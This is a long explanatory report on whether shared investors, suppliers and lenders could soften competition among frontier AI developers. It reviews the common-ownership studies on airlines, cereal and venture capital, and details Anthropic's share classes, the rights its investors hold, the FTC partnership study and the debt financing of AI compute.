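| Each airline on a route, corrected for changing market shares | +6.8% | Azar and colleagues, reply |
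| Other ownership data, three versions | −0.5% to +0.3% | Lewis and Chugh |
| Other ownership data, least cleaned version | +3.1% | Lewis and Chugh |

The alternative data do not record which shares carry votes, which is a serious gap. They are also more volatile, and random errors in a measure tend to push its estimated effect towards zero. Still, the result depends to an uncomfortable degree on the list of shareholders.

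Other methods have not settled the dispute. Tecu describes two models in which fares and market shares affect each other, one that found no effect of common ownership on fares and one that did.

*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2021) separated investors' stakes in several airlines from their stakes in other industries. Greater common ownership among airlines was associated with higher fares, while greater common ownership across industries was associated with lower fares. Common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, was associated with lower fares, and common ownership by other investors with higher fares. This fits the argument that investors who hold shares across the whole economy gain less from high fares because they also own companies that buy air travel.

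### Breakfast cereal

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry*, tested pricing theories directly instead of using the index. They used shop-scanner data from 2007 to 2017 to estimate how customers switch between cereals when prices change. They then calculated the profit margin each theory predicts for each cereal and subtracted it from the price to get the implied cost of making that cereal.

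A theory of pricing can be tested by checking whether the costs it implies change with ingredient prices as real costs would. The price of rice should affect the cost of Rice Krispies but not of Wheaties, which contains no rice. If the implied cost of Wheaties moves with the price of rice, the theory's profit margin is probably wrong. On this test, the data fitted the theory that companies maximise their own profit much better than the theory that they also count their rivals' profits.

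The ownership history supports the same conclusion. The Kellogg Foundation, an undiversified charity with a large stake in Kellogg's, should have made the company compete harder than its rivals, but Kellogg's had relatively high margins. Post changed hands several times, and its prices generally did not follow those changes. In a summary of the cereal study, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson add that a regression like the one for airlines would have suggested that common ownership lowers cereal prices by 3–4% for each 1,000 points.

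The test can reject the idea that managers act on 30% or more of the incentive from common ownership. Below that, the two theories predict margins too similar to tell apart. *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry* calculates that General Mills would put a weight of 0.60 on Kellogg's profits if its managers acted fully on their shareholders' interests. The test could therefore have missed an actual weight of up to roughly 0.18, which is more than the 0.137 implied by Google's stake in Anthropic. Ederer (2021), in *Discussion of “Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry”*, praised the paper for establishing where common ownership does not matter, which is a narrower conclusion than that it never matters.

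### Pay, meetings and letters

If common ownership does raise fares, investors' incentives must somehow reach managers. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz, 2023) proposes executive pay as the channel. Shared investors need only tolerate pay that ties managers' wealth weakly to the company's performance. Those managers then have less reason to do the hard work of cutting costs, so the company has higher costs and prices, and its rivals keep more customers.

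Their data support the link between common ownership and executive pay. According to Tecu's description of the study, executives' total wealth depends less on their company's performance where its investors own more of its competitors. The researchers also looked for changes in pay when companies joined stock-market indices, which changes common ownership by bringing in index funds as owners.

Earlier researchers seemed to find the opposite, but they looked at annual pay, which leaves out the shares and options an executive already holds. Critics also object that a company that becomes more efficient should gain more than its rivals lose, so even investors who own shares in all of them would want efficiency. The paper's model shows that this is not necessarily true, but a link between ownership and pay does not establish a link between ownership and prices.

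Tecu also cites a case in which investors intervened directly. They held stakes in several American shale oil and gas companies, and they met executives and wrote letters to discourage them from expanding production. The executives seem to have listened. Such cases are rare in the literature. *Does Common Ownership Raise Antitrust Concerns?* (2025) still describes the lack of direct evidence as a significant gap, because most researchers infer investors' influence from prices, margins or mergers. *A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature*, which Gerardi co-wrote, finds little sign of weaker competition in the newest and most credible studies. Gerardi has also criticized the airline study, but the review does not claim that the question is settled.

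### Venture investors who back rival start-ups

Venture investors often sit on a young company's board and decide whether to put in more money, which gives them more influence over it than BlackRock has over an airline.

*Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2023) followed individual drug projects at start-ups that shared a venture investor. When one start-up fell behind another, the shared investor tended to steer the lagging start-up's research directly, by holding back its projects, withholding funding or redirecting its work.

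It is harder to tell whether an investor in two rival drug companies does harm by ending funding for one of them. According to the paper, this can make innovation more efficient because the two companies no longer pay for the same research. But patients might have gained from a second drug, which could have worked better or lowered the price of the first. Investors also have good reasons to stop weak projects, so researchers have to separate the effect of owning a rival from an ordinary decision to stop funding a company that is falling behind.

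In their working paper *Common Ownership and Startup Growth*, Eldar, Grennan and Waldock found that start-ups with shared investors raised more money, failed less often and were more likely to end in a successful sale or stock-market listing. To measure the effect, they used changes in state law that let companies waive some claims over conflicts of interest, which made it safer for investors to serve competing companies. Investors who know an industry well may give better advice and introductions, but a start-up can also do well because its rivals compete less hard. Growth figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

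Shared investors can also pass information from one company to another. *Exposed* (Pahnke, McDonald, Wang and Hallen, 2015) studied start-ups that made devices for minimally invasive surgery. Companies connected to a competitor through a shared venture investor innovated less, and the loss depended on how much opportunity and motive the investor had to pass on what it knew. *Exposed* infers the leaks from this pattern and does not observe them directly. It is still the clearest finding that a company can be harmed by its own investor, and this harm does not require a plan to raise prices.

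These three results are compatible, because a shared investor may help its companies as a group and still sacrifice one of them. None of the studies measures what customers paid.

### What carries over to AI developers

The airline researchers could compare more than 7,000 routes over 14 years. The five leading frontier AI developers sell similar services to much the same customers, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Their products also change quickly. When a new model does more for less money, a 4% effect of ownership on its price would be very hard to detect. Neither the airline estimate nor the cereal result can substitute for a measurement of AI prices.

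In late 2016 the seven largest shareholders of American Airlines held almost half of it, and all seven were also among Southwest's ten largest. Shared investors have much less power over an AI developer whose founder holds most of the votes. Their influence through executive pay also looks weak where founders and executives hold a lot of their own company's stock, since those people's wealth then depends heavily on its success.

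The venture studies are closer to the AI case, but a fund with 1% of Anthropic and no board seat is in a weaker position than the main backer of a drug start-up. Withholding money works best against a company with few other sources of funding. OpenAI and Anthropic have hundreds of investors, so a single fund that refused to invest again would probably change little. A smaller developer that depends on one or two shared investors would be more vulnerable to this pressure.

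The main airline and cereal studies do not cover investors that are also suppliers, which are central in AI. Google can learn about Anthropic's needs by selling it computing power, even without a board seat. The finding on medical devices may therefore apply better to cloud companies than to most venture funds, if information from the supply contract reaches the people who build the competing model. However, cloud companies also have a reason not to hold back a developer, because they would lose revenue from a customer, while investors in lagging drug start-ups usually had no such revenue to lose.

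## What rights investors hold over a developer's decisions

A cloud company that learns a developer's plans through a supply contract can use them without any formal power over the developer. To change the developer's prices or spending, it needs a legal right or a threat that managers take seriously. Both usually come from company charters, share purchases and loan contracts, and Anthropic's listing made many of its own agreements and governing documents public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing's 33 exhibits include an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

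### Votes

Shareholders vote on who sits on the board, whether the company merges and whether its charter changes, but not on prices or research budgets. An investor's votes affect prices and budgets only if managers fear that the investor could help replace the directors.

At Anthropic, outside investors can't make that threat. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. Strategic investors mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profit but no votes except where the law requires them. All seven suppliers in the $26 billion private placement agreed to buy Class N, according to The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026).

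A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters at Anthropic and no claim on profit. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. A majority of the members directs the vote, so four of them can decide it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Issuing more shares doesn't reduce the 50.1%, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, and the arrangement makes an unwanted takeover harder.

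The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of all votes after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*. Together with the Class F share, these give the founders about 61% of the votes. An index fund that owned a tenth of the Class A shares would have about 5% of the votes, and the founders would outvote it even if every other outside shareholder sided with it. The voting part of a shared investor's control rights in the profit-weight formula is therefore close to zero, however large the investor's cash-flow rights are.

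Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon can't vote its stake, but if it sold the stake to such a buyer, the buyer could vote it. The sale would dilute the votes of other Class A holders without changing the 50.1%.

### Board seats and observer seats

Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve large commitments and see confidential plans. An investor can influence these decisions if one of its partners is a director. But the law requires directors to act for the company, not for the fund that nominated them, and the rest of the board can outvote one director.

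The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, chose most of the company's directors. It holds Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Class A and Class F holders elect three other directors: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, and a third whom the company had not yet named in September (Wang, Kerber and Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). The founders hold most of those votes, so no outside investor can put a director on the board without the support of the trust or the founders.

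The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. The newsletter thezvi concludes from a close reading of the filing that they can do so if the employees support them. Employees have a separate class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on certain matters. Which of these groups prevails makes little difference to shared investors, because they belong to none of them.

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. The directors can lawfully refuse a demand that would raise profits, which weakens an investor's argument that they must choose the most profitable course.

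A board observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but cannot vote. The role gives an investor early warning of decisions and a chance to argue about them, although boards commonly ask observers to leave during discussions of conflicts of interest. Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Explained*.

### Vetoes

Venture investors often negotiate the right to block a sale of the company or an issue of new shares that would rank ahead of theirs. They can't use a veto to force a developer to raise prices or test a model for longer, but they can trade their consent for something else they want. These rights usually come with preferred stock and end when that stock converts into common shares at a public offering.

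Delaware law gives Anthropic's strategic investors one narrow veto. A class of shareholders generally gets its own vote on any charter amendment that would worsen its special rights. According to Asianet Newsable, Amazon was to hold 33.9% of the Class N shares and Google 31.6%. Neither would have a majority, but the two competitors would together hold 65.5%, enough to block such an amendment. The veto protects the terms of their own shares and doesn't extend to what Anthropic charges or builds.

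### Caps on ownership

An ownership cap stops an investor from gradually taking over a company by limiting how many shares it can hold. The cap can also suit the investor, because a large stake sometimes brings extra accounting or regulatory duties. That may be why Amazon declined to waive its cap.

The 12% cap and Amazon's projected 14.7% stake may be based on different share counts. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 14.7% of the roughly 13.1 billion shares expected to exist after the offering, but exactly 12% of 16 billion. That larger total is still below the fully diluted count of roughly 18 billion, so it could include some of the promised shares.

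On this reading, Amazon converted its notes up to the cap and left the rest, convertible into another 1.56 billion shares, as debt. The cap might instead exclude Amazon's other stock and apply only to shares converted from notes. The first reading is plausible but unproven without the contract's definition.

Caps like Google's 14.99% limit do little to change an investor's incentives. If Google's $10 billion purchase in the private placement had taken it over a contractual threshold, it would have received fewer shares and put the remaining money into a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The note would still gain value as Anthropic did, so a cap limits an investor's potential votes much more than its interest in the company's profits.

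### Money paid in stages

An investor that pays in stages can make later payments depend on results. In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion if the company met performance targets, according to Mediafax's *Google intenționează să investească până la 40 de miliarde de dolari*. Rijo reports from the exhibits that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, as US rules allow for details that a company treats as confidential and immaterial, so outsiders can't tell how hard they are to meet.

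Revenue targets also give a developer a reason to cut prices and win customers, including Gemini's. When each customer costs something to serve, the price that brings in the most revenue is lower than the price that brings in the most profit. Google may well accept this, even though a rival might want softer competition, because it earns money from Anthropic's growth as a shareholder and as a supplier.

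Press accounts differ on how much of Google's money is still to come. Infobae counts the $10 billion private placement towards the $30 billion, which would leave $20 billion. NDTV Profit describes a $20 billion provision for notes, which the same purchase would reduce to $10 billion.

Sources also disagree about Amazon's promise of up to $15 billion in instalments. Mint reports that each instalment depends on Anthropic reaching a level of computing capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, draws on Amazon's quarterly report and instead describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers the capacity. Under the terms Mint reports, Amazon could withhold money if Anthropic expanded too slowly. Under the credit facility, Anthropic has no such target to meet, but a construction delay at Amazon would hold up both the chips and the loan. The facility expires 30 months after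 the listing, in May 2029.

### Refusing to fund the next round

A private company with only a few months' cash has to listen to the investors it expects to fund its next year. An existing investor can do particular damage by staying out of a funding round, because new investors may assume it knows something bad about the company. The investor has this power even without a contractual right, and may never have to state the threat.

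Anthropic was in a much stronger position. It had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the filing as quoted by thezvi. The November offering and placement raised more than $107 billion. Google's conditional $30 billion is about an eighth of these sums combined, ignoring anything Anthropic spent between June and November. But Anthropic has promised to buy compute worth several times its cash, so it could still need investors if its revenue is lower than expected.

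Once a company is listed, its investors can threaten to sell their shares. Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that Amazon's agreement with the banks behind Anthropic's offering barred any sale for 27 days after pricing, then released only 1.8% of its holding, with the last restrictions lasting up to 365 days. Even after that, a large sale would be expensive for Amazon because it would push down the value of whatever it kept. Amazon's position, including its unconverted notes, was worth $386 billion in early December.

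Amazon and Google have more leverage over Anthropic as business partners than as investors. PitchBook (2026) notes that if either reduced its commitment, Anthropic would lose both revenue and funding. Cloud marketplaces still brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Amazon would have this leverage even if it owned no shares. Its stake gives it a reason not to use that leverage, since anything that hurts Anthropic's sales also hurts Amazon's investment.

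### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft's rights

A nonprofit chooses OpenAI's directors. From 2019, the nonprofit's board controlled the company that took investors' money, and investors were entitled to profits up to a fixed limit. In October 2025, OpenAI turned that company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with conventional shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of OpenAI Group and the right to appoint and remove its directors.

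Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was slightly larger than the OpenAI Foundation's, but it did not give Microsoft the power to choose the board. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation gains financially when its company does well, which lowers the weight OpenAI puts on its rivals' profits.

Microsoft's main rights came from its commercial contracts. Several of those rights depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

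| Right | Before October 2025 | Under the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Financial claim | Share of profits up to a limit | About 27% of the shares |
| Use of OpenAI's technology | Until OpenAI's board declared AGI | Models and products until 2032, including after AGI |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | An independent panel must confirm the board's claim |
| New computing contracts | Right of first refusal | No such right, but OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
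| Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI | Restricted | Free to pursue it alone or with others |

Microsoft gave up some control over where OpenAI bought compute. In return, OpenAI's directors could no longer end Microsoft's licence by declaring AGI on their own. During the negotiations, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to change its structure, which gave Microsoft something close to a veto even though it had no seat on the board.

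### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no vote or board seat and heard the news only shortly before the public.

Within three days of Altman's removal, Microsoft offered jobs to him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board stepped down. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, so staff stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors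 who had removed him left the board.

Microsoft's offer was credible because the company had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. The offer worked because almost all of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back. If they had accepted the board's decision, Microsoft could have hired two executives, but someone else would still have run OpenAI. The episode shows that an investor without votes can help reverse a board's most important decision when employees side with the investor. It is weaker evidence that investors can influence prices or safety budgets, because few employees would threaten to resign over those.

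Microsoft didn't yet own a stake in Anthropic, so it wasn't acting as a shared investor either. OpenAI's directors, who held no shares in the company, posed the most direct threat to competition that month by discussing a merger with Anthropic. Dario Amodei rejected the proposal, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

After Altman's return, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were looking into the partnership.

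### Consultation, information and the FTC staff study

Investors can also negotiate a right to be consulted before a developer makes a decision, or to see its technical and financial data. The developer can ignore their advice, so consultation gives an investor influence only if it has some other power over the developer. The data is useful even without such power, especially to an investor that builds competing models.

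The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collected the best evidence on these rights. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to provide information on three partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers for a study without bringing a case. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to public reports cited in the study.

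The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and some revenue-sharing rights. They also had varying rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, and in some cases could influence a developer through board seats. The agreements left open the possibility of a cloud company later buying its partner outright. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services, which reduced the investor's potential loss.

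Cloud companies had broader information rights than ordinary shareholders would expect. They could get access to a developer's intellectual property, model performance, finances and future infrastructure needs. Some partners could place engineers inside each other's companies, share training data and design chips together. The developers got discounted computing and a way to reach the cloud companies' customers.

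The FTC staff identified three areas to watch. A cloud company might limit other developers' access to compute or skilled engineers to favour its partner. Contracts and technical barriers might make it hard for a developer to change suppliers. A cloud company might also use what it learned about its partner to build competing products. The third concern resembles the finding on medical-device start-ups, but here the staff read the contracts that made the information available and did not observe anyone misusing it.

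The study's documents run only to September 2024. FTC staff combined or anonymised many details to protect confidential information, so a reader of the summary can't tell which cloud company had which control right. The staff warned that each term may not apply to every partnership. They also stated that they had not carried out a formal legal or economic analysis or judged whether anyone had broken the law. Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, agreed with part of the study and dissented from part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The study is good evidence that cloud investors had some means of influence in 2024, but it provides no evidence that they used them to steer prices or safety spending.

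### How the deals have changed since the study

These investments have grown. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by the time of the October 2026 filing, with an option on another $20 billion, according to Mint. Google invested $10 billion after its April deal and another $10 billion in November. Microsoft and Amazon now each have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

This eases one of the staff's concerns, because a developer with several cloud suppliers can use their competition to negotiate better terms. But it makes the concern about information more serious. In 2024 each cloud company in the study had insight into one outside developer. Microsoft now has commercial relationships with two that compete directly with each other, and it also builds its own models.

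Cloud companies' formal control looks weaker than the 2024 findings might suggest, at least at Anthropic, where Amazon has no vote, director or observer. Informal access is harder to rule out. In June 2026 The Information reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about one of Anthropic's models (*Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*). Amazon is Anthropic's reseller and competitor as well as its investor, so the complaint alone does not show which interest Jassy had in mind, or that Amazon's shares gave it extra weight.

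## What lenders and supplier credit can add

A lender loses money if the borrower fails but, unlike a shareholder, gains nothing extra when the borrower does well. A lender therefore has more reason than a shareholder to dislike price cuts and heavy spending that could leave the borrower unable to pay. If the lender also lends to the borrower's rival, it has to worry about the rival's losses too.

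Suppose developers A and B are each worth $80 billion and each owe $60 billion. A price cut by A would raise A's value to $110 billion and lower B's to $40 billion.

| Who is affected | Value before the cut | Value after the cut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender to A only | $60 billion | $60 billion | None |
| Lender to both | $120 billion | $100 billion | −$20 billion |
| Owner of all the shares in both | $40 billion | $50 billion | +$10 billion |

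B's shares can't be worth less than zero, so its lender bears the last $20 billion of the loss. The lender to both developers would want to stop this price cut, while the shareholder in both would welcome it. If each developer owed only $30 billion, B could still repay its loan after the cut. The lender would then have no reason to object, and the shareholder would lose $10 billion. So shared lending matters most when at least one borrower might default.

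Debt can also make a company compete harder. In *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, Brander and Lewis (1986) modelled firms whose shareholders keep the gains from a risky expansion while lenders bear the worst losses. Those firms produce more than they would without debt. A lender that wants its borrowers to compete less aggressively therefore needs some way to restrain them.

### How a lender gets a say

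A loan contract might include covenants that require the borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash, or forbid it to sell important assets or borrow more without the lender's consent. Managers who comply can usually set prices and budgets as they like.

If the borrower breaks a covenant, the lender can usually stop lending and demand the whole loan back at once. It seldom wants to, because that could bankrupt the borrower. More often it overlooks the breach in return for a fee, a higher interest rate or a limit on spending. A lender can also set conditions when a loan falls due and the borrower needs a new one, even if nothing has gone wrong.

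Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, compared American companies that had fallen just below a loan covenant's threshold for net worth or short-term assets with companies that had stayed just above it. The two groups should be much alike, except that lenders gain new rights over companies in breach. The companies in breach cut their quarterly investment by about 1% of their capital, or roughly 13% of what they had been investing. The cuts were concentrated among companies whose lenders had more reason to distrust managers or less information about them.

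Some lenders restrict investment from the start. In *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009) read 3,720 loan agreements between banks and listed companies and found that 32% explicitly limited capital spending. Lenders were more likely to impose a limit as the borrower's credit worsened. These two studies provide firmer evidence of influence than anything on common ownership, because the contracts state the lender's powers and the timing of a breach is known. But they concern lenders protecting their own loans, which they would do even if they had never lent to the borrower's rivals.

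### Studies of shared lenders

*Bank Concentration and Product Market Competition* (Saidi and Streitz, 2021) uses bank mergers to study the effect of sharing a lender. When two banks merge, lending concentration rises in industries where both were active and hardly changes elsewhere. More competitors then share a bank without having chosen to.

Saidi and Streitz found higher markups, meaning larger gaps between prices and costs, where lending was more concentrated. Yet banks with a large share of an industry's loans charged lower interest rates, which would be odd if they were simply exploiting their market power. Saidi and Streitz argue that expensive debt pushes a company to compete more aggressively, which hurts the bank's other borrowers in the industry. A bank that lends to many companies in an industry therefore gains from keeping rates low. The effect was stronger in industries where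 one company's expansion leads its rivals to shrink.

On this account, cheaper credit is enough to raise markups without the bank telling anyone what to charge. The weakness is that a bank merger can also change which companies get loans, and if fewer new competitors find funding, markups could rise for that reason.

Debt can also affect prices without a shared lender. *Do LBO Supermarkets Charge More?* (Chevalier, 1995) tracked local supermarket prices after buyouts that loaded chains with debt. Prices rose where the chain's rivals were also heavily indebted. They fell where a few rivals with little debt dominated the market, apparently because those rivals were trying to drive the indebted chain out. A developer that borrows heavily might therefore raise its prices, or a richer competitor such as Google might start a price war against it.

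### The debt behind frontier AI

Anthropic reported $6.2 billion of current debt at the end of June 2026, all of it convertible notes held by Amazon, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Separate companies do much of the borrowing that pays for Anthropic's computing. They buy chips or buildings and rent them to Anthropic.

Anthropic's own bank credit line works like a large overdraft. The company can borrow up to $15 billion over five years, at 0.75 to 1.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate if it has an investment-grade credit rating. The banks' hold on Anthropic weakens as its finances improve, because they give up their guarantees and collateral if at least two of the three main rating agencies rate it investment grade.

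For the largest chip deal, the lenders set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own the equipment and lease it out. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes two layers of debt. First-lien lenders have the first claim on the equipment, and second-lien lenders are paid from what remains. Broadcom, which designs the chips with Google, protects the first-lien lenders if the chips lose value.

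If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion. Its liability could reach about $43 billion. The chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), may be hard to lease to anyone else because relatively few customers use them, which makes it costly for a lender to carry out a threat to repossess them.

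In June, the investment managers Apollo and Blackstone financed an earlier chip vehicle for Anthropic with private credit, which comes from investment funds and insurers instead of banks. Broadcom guaranteed up to $29 billion of the vehicle's debt and could take over the lease or sell the equipment after a default, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. While the deal was being arranged, Semafor reported interest rates of 4.75–5% on the debt backed by Broadcom and 8.75–9% on the $4.6 billion without its backing. Lenders with the guarantee can rely on Broadcom's credit, so they have little reason to watch how Anthropic runs its business.

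The lenders without a guarantee had good reason to monitor the borrower but little power to make demands. Anthropic had not given some of them the detailed financial information that borrowers normally provide, and they turned the deal down, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*.

Companies also borrow specifically for data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's American buildout, of which about $35 billion pays for chips. Most of the rest presumably pays for five sites run by the data-centre company Fluidstack. Meta used a similar structure in October 2025, when it moved its Hyperion site in Louisiana into a joint venture 80% owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. The bond manager PIMCO reportedly bought most of the venture's debt.

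SoftBank's $10 billion loan is the closest reported case to a loan secured on an investor's shares in a developer, but SoftBank hasn't pledged its OpenAI shares. The lenders have no contract with OpenAI, so they could pressure only SoftBank.

| Kind of debt | Lender | Borrower | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank credit line | Banks led by Morgan Stanley | Anthropic | Up to $15 billion |
| Loan secured on chips | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone | Vehicle leasing to Anthropic | $63 billion |
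| Private credit, also secured on chips | Apollo and Blackstone | Vehicle leasing to Anthropic | About $35 billion |
| Data-centre company | PIMCO and other bond investors | Venture owned by Blue Owl's funds and Meta | About $27 billion |
| Supplier notes | Broadcom or a partner it chooses | Anthropic | Up to $42 billion |
| Loan linked to shares in a developer | SoftBank's lenders | SoftBank | $10 billion |

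### Broadcom's $42 billion of notes

Anthropic has committed to pay $125.2 billion over five years to lease TPUs through Broadcom. Under an agreement from March 2026, it can cover up to $42 billion of that, about a third, by issuing convertible notes to Broadcom or a financing partner Broadcom names, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Anthropic didn't expect to issue any notes before its IPO, so the $42 billion is a limit on future borrowing.

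The notes never provide Anthropic with cash. Rijo explains from the contract that they can only stand in for the quarterly lease fees. Interest is normally 9% a year, and the contract adds it to the debt every quarter, so Anthropic doesn't pay it in cash either.

At 9% interest compounded quarterly, as in the contract, a $1 billion note would grow to $1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ = $1.56 billion after five years. Annual compounding would give $1 billion × 1.09⁵ = $1.54 billion. If Anthropic drew the full $42 billion in 20 equal quarterly amounts and converted or repaid nothing, it would owe about $52 billion on the day of the last draw.

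The terms get worse for Anthropic if its business weakens. Notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest, which would turn $1 billion into $1.90 billion over five years. UA.News, citing a report by Fortune, links the higher rate to missed revenue conditions and adds that the notes may then convert into shares at 85% of the market price. A holder could exchange $1 billion of notes for about $1.18 billion of stock. Anthropic would have to issue more shares if its share price were lower at that point.

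In April 2026, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account as security for Broadcom, and it may have to add more. Anthropic leases the chips rather than owning them, so it can't offer them as collateral. Some failures to pay or meet other obligations could make much of the remaining lease due immediately. They could also, Reuters reports, limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay that amount, so Anthropic could lose access to the credit when it needed it most.

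These terms would give Broadcom considerable bargaining power if Anthropic struggled. It could offer to waive a default in exchange for, say, higher prices for Claude or a smaller research budget. But Broadcom also earns money whenever Anthropic expands. Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, describe Broadcom's support for the June deal as a risky way to sell more chips. A supplier that lends to a developer may therefore want it to build faster, as long as it can still pay, whereas a bank might want it to build more slowly.

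### Lenders to more than one developer

Several banks lend to both OpenAI and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some of the banks behind Anthropic's May 2025 credit line had already backed OpenAI's $4 billion line. Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley were on the lists published at the time for both credit lines. Morgan Stanley has since led Anthropic's larger credit line and helped arrange the $63 billion chip financing. It and Goldman Sachs also led the banks that sold Anthropic's shares to the public, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Fees from share sales and new loans give a bank more reason than an ordinary lender has to welcome a developer's expansion.

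Blackstone is both a shareholder in Anthropic and a lender to it. GIC lists it among the significant investors in an Anthropic funding round, and it is the only provider of the committed second-lien money in the $63 billion deal. Jiang, Li and Shao (2010), in *When Shareholders Are Creditors*, found that companies paid 0.18 to 0.32 percentage points less on loans when one of the lenders also held their shares. They attribute this partly to less conflict between shareholders and lenders, since an investor that is both has less to gain from risks taken at the lender's expense. Blackstone's shares may therefore make it a more relaxed lender to Anthropic than a bank with no stake.

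Blackstone and Apollo could also become shared lenders on a much larger scale. Broadcom set up a financing platform with them to pay for more than 20 gigawatts of computing for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI (Broadcom, 2026). The platform's first $35 billion went to Anthropic's chips. In August, Broadcom was reportedly seeking up to $100 billion of debt for Anthropic and other companies, possibly including OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing*, 2026).

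Broadcom has the most varied interests. It bought $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in the November placement, about 0.09% of the company, as capefearadvisors calculates from the final prospectus. It has promised the notes and guaranteed other companies' loans for Anthropic's chips. It also makes chips with Google, OpenAI and Meta, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. A price war that ruined Anthropic could cost Broadcom tens of billions of dollars, but a truce in which all four developers bought fewer chips would reduce its sales.

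The banks behind the $63 billion deal plan to sell its debt to bond investors in 2027. Many small bondholders would find it harder to agree on demands than a few banks would, but one fund could become a shared lender by buying the debt of several developers.

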